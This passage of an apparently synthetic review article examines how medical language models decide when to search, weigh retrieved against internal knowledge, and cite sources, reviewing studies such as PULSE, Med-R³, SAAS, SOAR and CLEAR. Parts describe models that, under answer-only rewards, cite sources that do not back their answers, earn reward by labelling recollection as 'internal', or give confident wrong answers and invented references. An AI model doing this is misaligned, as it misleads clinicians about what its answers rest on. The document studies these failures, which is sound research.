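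To separate the benefit of the evidence from the benefit of good timing, Zhao and colleagues replaced PULSE's trigger with a random one that searched after 55% of Qwen's steps on the JAMA cases. Accuracy was 50.3% without search, 55.3% with random searches and 58.8% with PULSE, which made a similar number of searches to the random trigger. So about five of the 8.5 points PULSE gained came from having the evidence, and 3.5 came from choosing when to search.

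Random timing also beat IRCoT, which searches at every step and scored 53.9%. The methods differ in what happens after a search as well as in how often they search. PULSE and the random trigger make the model rewrite the step, whereas IRCoT adds the passages and continues. Some of PULSE's lead over IRCoT may therefore come from the rewriting rather than from searching less often. A fairer comparison would search and rewrite at every step.

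### Results with public medical texts

Zhao and colleagues also ran two tests with corpora not written for the questions. In the first, the system searched about 160,000 textbook passages by keyword to answer questions about 500 JAMA cases.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without search | 51.4% | 0 |
| PULSE | 47.6% | 2.3 |
| IRCoT | 45.4% | 3.9 |
| SeaKR | 42.4% | 3.4 |

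Every method that searched did worse than plain reasoning. PULSE reduced performance the least, probably because it searched least. The researchers attribute the losses to gaps in the textbooks and to passages that were on the right subject but did not address the model's uncertainty. Even when a trigger correctly detects a wrong step, searching can make the answer worse if the corpus lacks the information needed to correct that step.

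The second test used 600 MedQA questions and StatPearls, a collection of medical review articles. PULSE scored 63.5%, compared with 61.7% without search and 61.3% for both IRCoT and SeaKR. It averaged one search per question and answered 38% of the questions without searching. However, its lead over reasoning without search was 11 questions out of 600, which could be due to chance.

The researchers changed more than the corpus between these tests. In the second, they used embedding search designed for medical text, added the original question to the query and told the model to ignore evidence that did not apply. PULSE and IRCoT also used a filter that kept at most one passage per search. These changes may have contributed as much to the better result as StatPearls did. Still, the result suggests that a trigger like PULSE needs a good retriever and a way to reject irrelevant passages before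 it can help.

PULSE also has practical limits. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants. It needs access to the model's hidden states, so a hospital could use it with an open model on its own computers but not with a commercial model accessed over the internet. It also relies on the model dividing its reasoning into clear steps.

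### Training the model to request a search

The second approach builds the decision into the model. Self-RAG, which Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, added markers called reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary. The model uses one marker to indicate whether to retrieve, and others to rate whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has just written, and how useful the answer is. The researchers used a separate model to insert these markers into example answers, then trained the Self-RAG model to write both the text and the markers. When the trained model produces the retrieval marker, the software pauses and runs a search.

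Self-BioRAG applied the same idea to medicine, using biomedical training examples and a biomedical corpus. Both systems decide whether to search by predicting the next token, so a developer can make the model search more or less often by changing how probable the retrieval marker must be to trigger a search.

The model learns this by imitation, which limits what it can learn. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training methods for search agents, points out that a model trained on finished examples tends to copy one way of breaking down a problem. In those examples, every step follows a correct one, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It also isn't trained on what happens when a search returns nothing useful.

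Most recent work therefore uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, with access to a search engine, and a program gives each attempt a score called the reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, what counts is how an attempt compares with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

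If two of four attempts are right (score 1) and two are wrong (score 0), the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces everything the model did in the two successful attempts, including any searches. If the model searched in both successful attempts and in neither failed one, it becomes more likely to search. If all four attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

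A model trained with a reward can learn when to search without anyone labelling which questions need evidence. But it learns whatever behaviour the reward favours, which may not be what its developers intended.

### How a reward shapes searching

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can teach it to search every time. Suppose it answers 70% of common questions correctly without searching and 80% with a search. On rare topics, it answers 20% correctly without searching and 70% with a search. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, searching raises the average reward on both kinds of question.

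Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.2 for each search. On common questions, a direct answer earns 0.70 on average and a search earns 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. On rare topics, a direct answer earns 0.20 and a search earns 0.50. The model should learn to search only for rare topics, which looks like the ideal policy.

The model does not start with these success rates. Early in training, it may write poor queries and misread the results, so searching might raise its accuracy on rare topics only from 20% to 25%. After the penalty, the average reward is then 0.05 for searching and 0.20 for answering directly. The model learns not to search, so it never gets the practice that would make searching worthwhile.

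### Models that stop searching

A model can abandon searching even without a penalty. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 10,521 medical questions, mostly from exams. The models could search a corpus of research papers, Wikipedia articles, textbooks and guidelines. Training had three stages:

- The first rewarded correct answers and reasoning that resembled good examples. It also gave a point to any attempt with at least three searches.
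- The second rewarded correct answers, strong sources and the use of retrieved facts in the reasoning. A systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, earned the most for source quality and expert opinion the least.
- The third rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

With the point for three searches, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 3.67 searches per question in the first stage and 4.56 in the last. Without it, the averages were 0.44 and 0.92. Lu and colleagues report that some models stopped searching altogether. The second stage's rewards for good sources did not fix this, presumably because a model that rarely searches rarely earns them.

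That comparison covers the number of searches but not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra searches were worth making. The threshold of three is also somewhat arbitrary, since it came from the average number of searches that another model, DeepSeek-R1, made while writing the example answers. The same reward applies to a question about a rare disease and to one that any medical student could answer, so it teaches the model to search often but not to be selective.

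Lu and colleagues then checked whether the trained model searched too much. For each search, they removed the retrieved documents and had the model write the next part again. They counted the search as unnecessary if another model judged the new text equivalent to the original. The model averaged 4.8 searches per question, but by this measure only 4.5% of searches were unnecessary, with rates from 3.5% to 5.4% across nine tests.

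This measure is lenient because it counts a search as useful whenever the text changes, even if the answer stays the same. On MedXpertQA, the model searched 6.8 times per question, and only 5.0% of those searches counted as unnecessary. Yet it got just 15.0% of the questions right, compared with 13.9% when it reasoned without searching. On MMLU-Med, a set of medical questions from a broader exam benchmark, the trained model scored 73.7% by reasoning alone and 75.8% with an average of 4.1 searches. It could already answer most of those questions correctly without searching, so a search had no wrong answer to correct. Judged by the final answers, the over-retrieval rate was much higher than 4.5%.

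Search also accounts for only part of the model's improvement, because training made the model much better at answering medical questions without it. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.7% across the nine tests when it answered directly. After training, it averaged 52.0% when it reasoned without search and 56.0% when it searched as well.

### Models that always search

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite problem when they trained models on general-knowledge questions. With a reward based only on answer quality, the model was searching on nearly every attempt by the 50th training step. It also kept searching after it had found enough evidence, and these redundant searches eventually made up about half of all its searches. They tested three models trained this way, and each one searched on every question it could have answered without help.

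A similar reward therefore led to constant searching in one study and almost none in the other, probably because searching helped much more in the first study before training began. In *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a simple search raised an untrained Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 18.1% to 30.4% on the same seven general-knowledge tests that the SAAS study used. On Lu and colleagues' medical tests, letting the same untrained model search as it reasoned raised its average only from 28.7% to 30.2%. Attempts with a search would therefore have earned clearly higher rewards on the general-knowledge tests but hardly any more on the medical ones.

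A clinical model trained on exam questions, which are the easiest to score automatically, can learn that searching rarely helps. It may then fail to search on questions about new guidelines or local protocols, where searching would help.

### Finding out what the model already knows

One way to discourage constant searching is to penalize it during training. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply, but accuracy was lower than without the penalty and training collapsed after about 250 steps. They also found that the right amount of searching changed as the model learned. The share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

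SAAS instead measures what the model can do at each point in training. It makes eight attempts at every question, four with search switched off and four with it on, and sorts the question into one of three groups:

| Result of the attempts | Conclusion | Penalty for a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the four attempts without search are right | Search is unnecessary | 0.05 for every search |
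| None is right without search, but at least one is right with it | Search is needed | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used |
| Anything else | Unclear | None |

The first two groups resemble the "right directly" and "rescued" cells of the table of rescues and harms, but they depend less on luck because the model makes repeated attempts. If three of the four attempts without search are right, a correct attempt with two searches earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while a correct attempt without search earns 1. Wrong answers get no penalty, but a correct answer always earns at least 0.75 because the model can search at most five times. The model therefore never gains by giving a wrong answer to save a search.

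The penalties begin only after accuracy stops improving, which gives the model time to learn how to search. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the start, the average accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter model was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. When they sorted the questions into groups only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8%.

The table compares SAAS with training on answer quality alone.

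| Model | Accuracy, answer quality only | Searches | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |

SAAS removed between 43% and 67% of the searches and lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. On TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact, the 7B model kept its accuracy of 74% with a quarter of the searches. On HotpotQA, where questions take several steps, its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. Many clinical questions also take several steps, so the average loss may understate the effect in medicine. The trained models still searched on 46% to 61% of the questions they could have answered without searching.

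On multiple-choice medical exams, SAAS would also treat some lucky guesses as evidence that search is unnecessary. The study used open-ended questions, which are hard to guess. If a model guesses at random four times on a four-option question, it will be right at least twice 26% of the time. SAAS would therefore put about a quarter of such questions in the "unnecessary" group and train the model not to look them up. A developer could avoid this by removing the options or requiring more correct attempts.

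The groups also depend on the answer key, which can go out of date. SAAS updates its groups as the model changes during training, but once training ends, the model's search habits don't adjust to changes in medical knowledge.

### Models that search but ignore the results

A model can also search at the right moment and then disregard what it finds. Huang and colleagues use the term evidence fabrication for reasoning that depends on facts absent from the retrieved text. They found it in 16.1% of responses from Search-R1, a search agent trained mainly on the correctness of its answers. The rate was 24.1% among wrong answers and 7.6% among right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made these judgements, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with 98.5%.

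Correct answers help explain how the habit develops. In one example, the question was where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase. The search results gave the treaty's date and background but not the place. Search-R1 supplied the correct place itself, which would have earned the full reward in training. A reward for correctness is the same whether an answer rests on the evidence or the model remembered or guessed it, so training reinforces both. A clinician who saw sources listed under such an answer would reasonably assume that they supported it.

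Huang and colleagues' method, SOAR, makes the model keep its internal knowledge separate from search results. Each time the model searches, the system also prompts it for its internal knowledge about the query, without showing it any of its earlier reasoning. The prompt then presents this response and the search results side by side, labelled "internal" and "external". The model must state which source it is using before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, the right format earns 0.2, and an answer that matches the stated source earns another 0.1.

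In a 3-billion-parameter model, separating the sources reduced fabrication to 6.8%, and adding the extra reward reduced it further to 4.1%. With both changes, the model averaged 41.4% accuracy on seven general-knowledge tests, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1.

Part of this reduction may come from how it was measured. SOAR puts the model's recollections in the same block of text as the search results, and the judge is instructed to check only whether the reasoning relies on facts in that block. If the judge saw SOAR's responses in this form, a recalled fact would count as grounded in a SOAR response but as fabricated in a Search-R1 response. Similarly, a model can earn the reward by declaring "internal" and repeating its own recollection. SOAR therefore makes an answer's origin easier to trace, but it does not ensure that a document supports the answer.

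Other rewards test the evidence more directly. Li and colleagues describe one in which the agent writes up the evidence it has found and earns the reward only if a second model, which stays fixed during training, answers the question correctly from that evidence. Another method rewards the agent according to how much more accurate answers are when they are based on its evidence rather than on a simple search. Both make it harder to earn credit for a search that found nothing useful. However, the second model may already know the answer, so these checks work best on questions it cannot answer without the evidence.

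Training can also reward each search as it happens, for example by adding points for new information and subtracting them for repetition. Unlike a single score at the end, this shows which searches helped. But Li and colleagues warn that such frequent rewards can lead a model to collect points without improving its answers, or to avoid searching altogether. They consider it more stable to base the reward mainly on the final answer and strictly limit the number of searches.

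## What should happen when the model's knowledge and the retrieved evidence disagree?

Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *CLEAR*, cite a finding that a model's internal knowledge and the external evidence conflicted in 19.2% of cases. The model's knowledge was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the evidence in 52.6%, so always trusting one side would be right only about half the time.

The figures come from *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 1,000 questions, with and without ten passages from Google Search. Only one of the four datasets, BioASQ, is biomedical, and the other three cover general knowledge. The two answers to a question count as conflicting when exactly one of them is right, which happened for 19.2% of questions. Retrieval corrected a wrong answer for 10.1% of questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one for 9.1%,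 so accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 55.5%.

The near tie is an average over very different datasets. Retrieval lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's quiz questions from 82.0% to 76.7%, but raised it on BioASQ's biomedical questions from 50.4% to 58.0%. So when the evidence and the model's memory disagreed on a biomedical question, the evidence was right more often, at least for a model from mid-2024.

A router has to predict whether the model's own answer or the retrieval-based one will be better before both are available. The alternative is to generate both answers and then choose between them. In Astute RAG, the model writes a short passage from its own knowledge, and the system adds it to the search results, labeled with its source. The model then groups the passages that agree, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable. It chose correctly in about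 80% of the conflicts and scored 61.7% overall, compared with the 64.6% that a perfect choice between the two original answers would have scored. Its advantage over ordinary retrieval was smaller on BioASQ, where it scored 60.1% against 58.0%.

### What a wrong document does to a right answer

Putting the evidence in the prompt and relying on the model to weigh it is risky. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested this on *HealthContradict*, a set of 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. The table gives averages for six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

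| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.813 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.477 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 |
| Both, wrong page first | 71.4% | 0.654 |

A single wrong page roughly halved accuracy, so the models often wrongly answered questions they could have answered correctly without it. Their confidence then did not help identify the wrong answers. When the prompt contained both pages, reversing their order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, and larger models that reason first may be misled less often.

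Han and colleagues also trained a detector to spot confidently wrong answers so that the system could decline to answer those questions. When the prompt contained only a wrong page and the system answered about half the questions, accuracy on those it answered was 20.4 points higher with the detector than with confidence alone. But this detector was trained only on prompts of that kind, and in practice no one knows in advance that the only document in the prompt is wrong. A version trained on other kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 0.460 on these prompts, which is worse than chance.

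### How CLEAR decides between three answers

CLEAR, published in September 2026, keeps its sources apart until each has produced an answer. In the standard version, one language model does all the steps except the web search:

1. The model answers from its own knowledge. It answers again using 16 passages from a fixed corpus of PubMed, textbooks and Wikipedia, and a third time using eight documents from a live web search.
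2. It grades each web document as high, medium or low quality, based on the source's authority, the date and the type of content.
3. Acting as a verifier, it compares the answers and their evidence and picks one of five routes: accept an answer that at least two sources share, keep the model's own answer, keep the corpus answer, accept the web answer, or search again.
4. If the verifier wants to accept a web answer that conflicts with the others, a guard tests it. The default is the answer that the model and the corpus share, or the model's own answer if all three differ. Without a high-quality web source, the guard returns the default. With one, the system runs a follow-up search and accepts the web answer only if the new evidence clearly supports it.
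5. If the verifier wants to keep an answer that the model and corpus share, but the web answer differs, an audit checks whether the shared answer is out of date. To change it, the audit needs at least one high-quality source or two of medium quality, and follow-up evidence that clearly favours the web answer.

The follow-up search targets the specific disagreement instead of repeating the original question. These searches are limited in number, and if the conflict remains, the guard and the audit both fall back on the default answer.

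Suppose a professional society has just shortened the antibiotic course for a common infection from ten days to five, and a clinician asks how long to treat a patient. The model's own answer is ten days, because that was the recommendation in its training text. The answer based on the corpus is also ten days, because the corpus contains only the old guideline. The web search finds the new guideline, so the third answer is five days. A majority vote would choose ten days, even though both of those answers are based on the same outdated advice.

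If CLEAR's verifier selects five days, the guard finds a high-quality source (the guideline itself), and the system searches to find out whether the new advice replaces the old and for which patients. If the verifier selects ten days, the audit leads to a similar search, so the clinician can get the current answer in either case.

Suppose the new guideline is behind a paywall and the search finds only two medium-quality news reports. If the verifier selects the new advice of five days, the guard rejects the change without searching further. If it selects ten days, the two reports are enough for the change to be considered in the audit. Under the published rules, the new advice can therefore be less likely to be accepted when the verifier already supports it. CLEAR also has no protection if the web search returns the old guideline, because all three answers then agree.

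Some conflicts have no single right answer because two current guidelines give different advice. CLEAR is designed to settle on one conclusion, whereas *ARCagent* (2026) reports both positions. Its developers compiled a register of four topics on which guidelines disagree, including graded exercise therapy, with each guideline's position. When a question matches one of these topics and the retrieved passages come from opposing guidelines, the prompt requires the model to state and attribute both positions. The clinician therefore sees the disagreement, but only for topics in the register. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) sorts retrieved evidence into supporting and refuting without a register and gives a source for each item, but it then reconciles the two sides and picks a single answer.

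### What adjudication gained on exam questions

Wang, Zhao and Chen compared CLEAR with each of its sources on MedQA, PubMedQA (500 questions about the findings of research papers) and NEJM-QA (655 questions from specialty board exams). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Source of the answer | MedQA | PubMedQA | NEJM-QA | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.38 | 79.40 | 84.12 | 87.48 |
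| Fixed corpus | 92.14 | 82.00 | 80.76 | 86.99 |
| Web only | 87.82 | 77.80 | 78.32 | 83.20 |
| CLEAR | 92.69 | 81.60 | 85.04 | 88.34 |

The web answers were clearly the worst, but including them did not make CLEAR worse, so the verifier and its checks must have rejected most of the bad ones. CLEAR answered only 21 more of the 2,428 questions correctly than the model alone, which could be chance. More than half of that gain came from PubMedQA, where the fixed corpus did slightly better than CLEAR. The corpus search had an advantage there because it found the abstract the question was based on 55% of the time.

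With Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, CLEAR raised accuracy from 72.19% to 79.97% on MedQA and from 66.56% to 73.74% on NEJM-QA. Extended versions reached 83.58% and 78.17%. These gains are too large to be due to chance, but they may not all come from adjudication. In the main experiments, GPT-4o ran the web searches, so Qwen had help from a stronger model. The researchers don't report Qwen's scores on the full tests with web evidence alone.

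A smaller test suggests that the choice of search tool matters. On NEJM-QA's 126 internal medicine questions, CLEAR with GPT-4o's search answered 95 correctly, compared with 81 for Qwen alone. With another search service, Tavily, CLEAR answered 89 correctly, compared with 84 for Qwen alone in that run and 85 for web evidence alone. CLEAR's lead over Qwen alone therefore fell from 14 questions to five.

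On MedRBench, a set of 1,453 patient cases from published reports, CLEAR also raised o3-mini's score from 71.30 to 82.38 and Qwen's from 61.05 to 74.74. But with o3-mini, the web search found the original report for 60.4% of the diagnosis cases and 75.0% of the treatment cases. Wang, Zhao and Chen checked that none of the retrieved documents contained the test questions. They regard finding the original report as normal for a good search, but a clinician's own patient has no published report to find.

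### The effect of the follow-up searches

With Qwen, the three exam tests triggered 123 follow-up searches, about one for every 20 questions, and only 12 led to an accepted revision. The overall score was 78.13% with these searches and 77.22% without them.

The 12 revisions can account for at most 12 of the 22 questions that make up the 0.91-point gain. The follow-up searches that left the default answer in place may also have helped by preventing bad changes, since the guard uses these searches to test a web answer before accepting it. Variation between runs could also account for some of the difference.

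### A failure on open-ended questions

On the hard subset of HealthBench, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.3334 to 0.2422. Conventional retrieval from the fixed corpus lowered it less, to 0.3051 at best. Since the graders mark more than accuracy, the drop may reflect poorer answer quality as well as wrong choices between sources.

Wang, Zhao and Chen suggest that o3-mini's direct replies were already strong and that extra evidence interfered with them. That does not explain why CLEAR raised Qwen's score from 0.3179 to 0.3444, even though Qwen's direct replies had scored nearly as well as o3-mini's.

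In the same test, a version of CLEAR that plans its queries and searches repeatedly scored 0.3334 with o3-mini and 0.3179 with Qwen, exactly the same as each model's direct replies. The paper describes the o3-mini result as a recovery to the level of direct answering and suggests that this version uses evidence more selectively, but it does not explain why the scores match to four decimal places on both models. An exact match would be very unlikely if the system had rewritten 1,000 replies using new evidence. It may have returned the direct replies unchanged, or someone may have copied the wrong scores into the table. Either way, these scores are not evidence that better searching fixed the problem.

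### The cost of running every path

A router can save a search or a model call, but adjudication gives up that saving. CLEAR makes at least five model calls before it writes the final reply: three to produce the answers, one to grade the web documents and one to run the verifier. It also runs two searches on every question, and each follow-up adds a search and a round of checking. The three answers can be produced at the same time, so the delay need not triple, but Wang, Zhao and Chen report neither delay nor cost.

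Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on the model. Based on the exam scores, CLEAR added one correct answer per 116 questions with o3-mini and one per 16 with Qwen. On most questions, choosing between the direct and retrieved answers doesn't affect accuracy. In the Astute RAG data, both were right or both were wrong more than 80% of the time.

Astute RAG compares the model's knowledge with the search results in a single prompt and uses less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval, but it doesn't separately check whether a new source should overturn an old consensus. *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) goes further than CLEAR by using disagreement between the model's candidate answers to write new queries. By default, it can repeat this for up to eight rounds.

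### Using a first answer to steer the search

A model can also use its direct answer to decide what to look up, rather than as an alternative to the retrieved answer. In *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a multiple-choice question, makes a provisional guess, and notes what would support the guess and what separates the leading options. It then writes three queries: one for evidence supporting the guess, one for facts that distinguish the options, and one for the meaning of key findings in the question. Each query retrieves five passages. In the final step, the model sees the question, the options and the merged passages, but not its guess.

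Withholding the guess is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression and read later evidence as confirming it. In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked which disorder causes severe anaemia at birth and guessed beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The query about differences between the options returned a passage saying that disorders of the beta chain usually appear between 4 and 12 months of age. With that passage and no reminder of its guess, the model correctly chose alpha-thalassaemia. A simple search with the question returned only evidence that beta-thalassaemia causes severe anaemia in childhood, and the model answered incorrectly.

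The guess can still influence the answer through the passages it brings in. In another case, a man developed kidney failure after a heart procedure because cholesterol had blocked small vessels. The model misread the biopsy as a sign of vasculitis, an inflammation of the vessels. All three queries repeated this mistake, and the final answer was wrong. A wrong first diagnosis similarly misdirected the search in Kim and colleagues' study.

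Chang and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on MedQA was 71.0% without retrieval, 69.1% with a simple search and 75.0% with HYPER. The next table combines MedQA with a second medical exam set and separates the results by whether the guess was right. "Paraphrased searches" means three reworded versions of the question.

| Provisional guess | No retrieval | Simple search | Paraphrased searches | HYPER |
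|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (6,888 answers) | 88.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| Wrong (2,560 answers) | 35.7% | 39.3% | 41.9% | 39.8% |

HYPER's advantage over a simple search comes almost entirely from questions where the guess was already right. It protects correct knowledge from distracting passages, but it is barely better than a simple search at correcting mistakes, and worse than searching with paraphrases. When the guess was wrong, the final answer repeated it 41.3% of the time. Removing the passages meant to support the guess left this figure unchanged, so they don't seem to cause the repetition, and the same model may just be making the same mistake twice.

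The study did not include a comparison in which the model saw the guess in the final step, so its results don't show how much withholding the guess helps. The method needs two extra model calls and two extra searches per question, and running all of MedQA took about 49% longer than with a simple search. With GPT-4.1, accuracy rose only from 93.0% without retrieval to 93.5%, a difference of about six questions.

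Another way to avoid anchoring is to make no guess. In *Decisions by Discrimination*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for textbook passages that mention both a key finding and one of the answer options. GPT-5 mini then writes a short statement of what would distinguish each option from the others. Adding these statements raised the average MedQA accuracy of five open models from 71.6% to 75.5% when the models reasoned step by step. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5 mini's own knowledge, because it could fill gaps where the textbooks had nothing. Both this method and HYPER rely on a list of possible answers, which a clinician's question rarely includes.

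## How do routing errors lead to unsupported or overconfident medical answers?

A clinician sees the answer but not the routing decision behind it. The answer can be false, unsupported or overconfident, and each fault can occur without the other two. Each answer in the table has just one of them. The answers concern the infection discussed earlier, for which a new guideline has shortened treatment from ten days to five.

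| Answer | Source cited | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probably ten days, though newer advice may exist | The old guideline, which recommends ten days | False |
| The guideline recommends five days | A study of how the body absorbs the antibiotic | Unsupported |
| Five days certainly works as well as ten | One small trial, which found this | Overconfident |

The overconfident answer may well be correct, but one small trial can't justify the word "certainly". Researchers also call a set of answers overconfident when the model's average confidence is higher than the share it gets right. This is a calibration failure, and it can't be seen in a single answer.

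*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three levels of support: the source exists, it backs the specific claim, and it is adequate for the user's situation. The old guideline exists and recommends ten days, but it is no longer adequate for treating a patient.

A wrong routing decision can lead to unsupported or overconfident answers in four ways. The system may skip a search it needed, cite passages that don't support its claim, answer when the search found too little, or use part of the evidence and leave out a contraindication. Most of the research on these failures is indirect, because nearly all the experiments involved no routing decision. Researchers instead removed an answer option, inserted chosen documents, or checked finished answers. The results show how models behave in the situations a bad routing decision creates, but not how often routers create those situations in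 clinical use.

### Answering from missing or outdated knowledge

A clinician asks whether a nine-year-old with narcolepsy can take pitolisant. The router classifies this as a simple question about a known drug and lets the model answer directly. The training text predates the US approval for children aged six and over, so the model replies firmly that the drug is only for adults.

Unsupported or overconfident answers can start with a router that fails to recognise questions the model can't answer reliably. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, measured this kind of error for a different decision, whether to pass a general-knowledge question from a small model to a larger one. A classifier trained on about 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions predicted which questions the small models would answer correctly. Its average AUROC was 0.662 on MMLU-Pro but fell to 0.546, close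 to chance, on TriviaQA, which it had not been trained on. Using the average log probability of the small model's own answer instead gave AUROCs of 0.681 on MMLU-Pro and 0.782 on TriviaQA. A clinical router trained on exam questions might fail in the same way on the questions that doctors ask.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still give a firm answer when the correct one is unavailable. The study took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", placed at a random position. The model had to choose an option and state its confidence. Choosing the new option counted as a correct abstention, and any other choice counted as an error.

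The first two columns of figures in the table are for the original questions. The last column shows the share of all questions on which the model chose a wrong option with a stated confidence above 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Abstained, option removed | Confidence, option removed | Confident errors, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
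| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

Every model abstained on fewer than 40% of the questions. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made less than half as many confident errors, because its stated confidence fell by about 12 points when the right option was missing. A router that uses GPT-5's stated confidence might therefore detect a problem that isn't apparent from the answer. LLaMA's stated confidence would mislead the router. It averaged 97%, while the probability LLaMA gave its chosen option averaged only 28%, close to an even split among four options.

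The paper reports that LLaMA chose a wrong option on 79.8% of questions and did so with high confidence on 82.8%, so one of these figures must be wrong. By the paper's definition, the share of wrong choices should be 84.4%.

The experiment also tests missing knowledge less directly than the paper's title suggests. The researchers removed the correct answer option, not facts about the patient. A model that knew the right answer would have been correct to conclude that none of the options was right, but the abstention option was not worded that way, which may partly explain the low abstention rates. The study also did not test retrieval or outdated facts. Outdated facts may be harder to catch because the model has a definite answer to give. In Guan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 sometimes chose the superseded recommendation even though "I don't know" was available.

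In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept all the original options and added a warning to the prompt. In the strongest version, the model was warned that the information might be insufficient and instructed to answer cautiously if uncertain. Accuracy and average confidence changed by about four points at most. Steady confidence may have been reasonable because the warnings removed nothing from the questions, although the researchers interpret it as a failure to respond to uncertainty. The warnings did reduce confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% of questions for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

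Public chatbots also rarely refuse to answer. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* describes an audit in which chatbots refused only two of 250 prompts and consistently sounded certain. The auditors wrote adversarial prompts on subjects prone to misinformation, so the chatbots may do better on routine questions.

### Citing passages that do not back the claim

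A clinician asks whether an antidepressant is safe for a patient with severe liver disease. The router sends the question to a general literature search, although the drug label would have been the better source. The search returns a trial of the drug that excluded patients with liver disease. The model answers that the drug is safe and cites the trial. The claim looks supported because the trial is about the right drug.

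*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) lists several kinds of bad citation: invented sources, real sources that the answer misrepresents, irrelevant sources, references too vague to find, and wrong identifiers. Its example of an irrelevant source is a vitamin C paper cited for bipolar disorder. A reader could spot that error from the paper's title, but would have to open the antidepressant trial to find the problem with that citation.

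*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system for measuring how often citations fail. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five models answered the questions and cited sources. Software then split each answer into single statements and downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it. On 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

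Models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of the addresses worked. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but its sources failed to support around 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. SourceCheckup tests only whether the cited pages support a statement, so an unsupported statement may still be true. The test is lenient in that it does not penalize irrelevant citations as long as one cited page supports each statement.

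GPT-4 also made a routing error in the study. It could search the web, but the standard prompt, which asked for sources, did not trigger a search, so the researchers had to tell it explicitly to use Bing. A user who asked only for sources might have received a direct answer with remembered or invented references.

These figures are from January 2024, and the models are long out of date. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a biomedical article supports a claim, then used it to check answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven citation instructions. The instruction strongly affected how many citations were valid and how many claims they backed. GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o, with a similar rate of unsupported ones, so a typical GPT-5 answer would contain more unsupported claims.

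The checker makes mistakes. On five sets of claims paired with articles, it agreed with the reference labels about 73% of the time, about the same as GPT-5, though some of the disagreements came from faulty labels. Jin and colleagues also ran it on recent clinical guidelines and manually checked 100 of the citations it flagged. A significant proportion did fail to support the guideline's statement. A system can therefore quote a guideline accurately and still repeat a claim that the guideline's source doesn't support.

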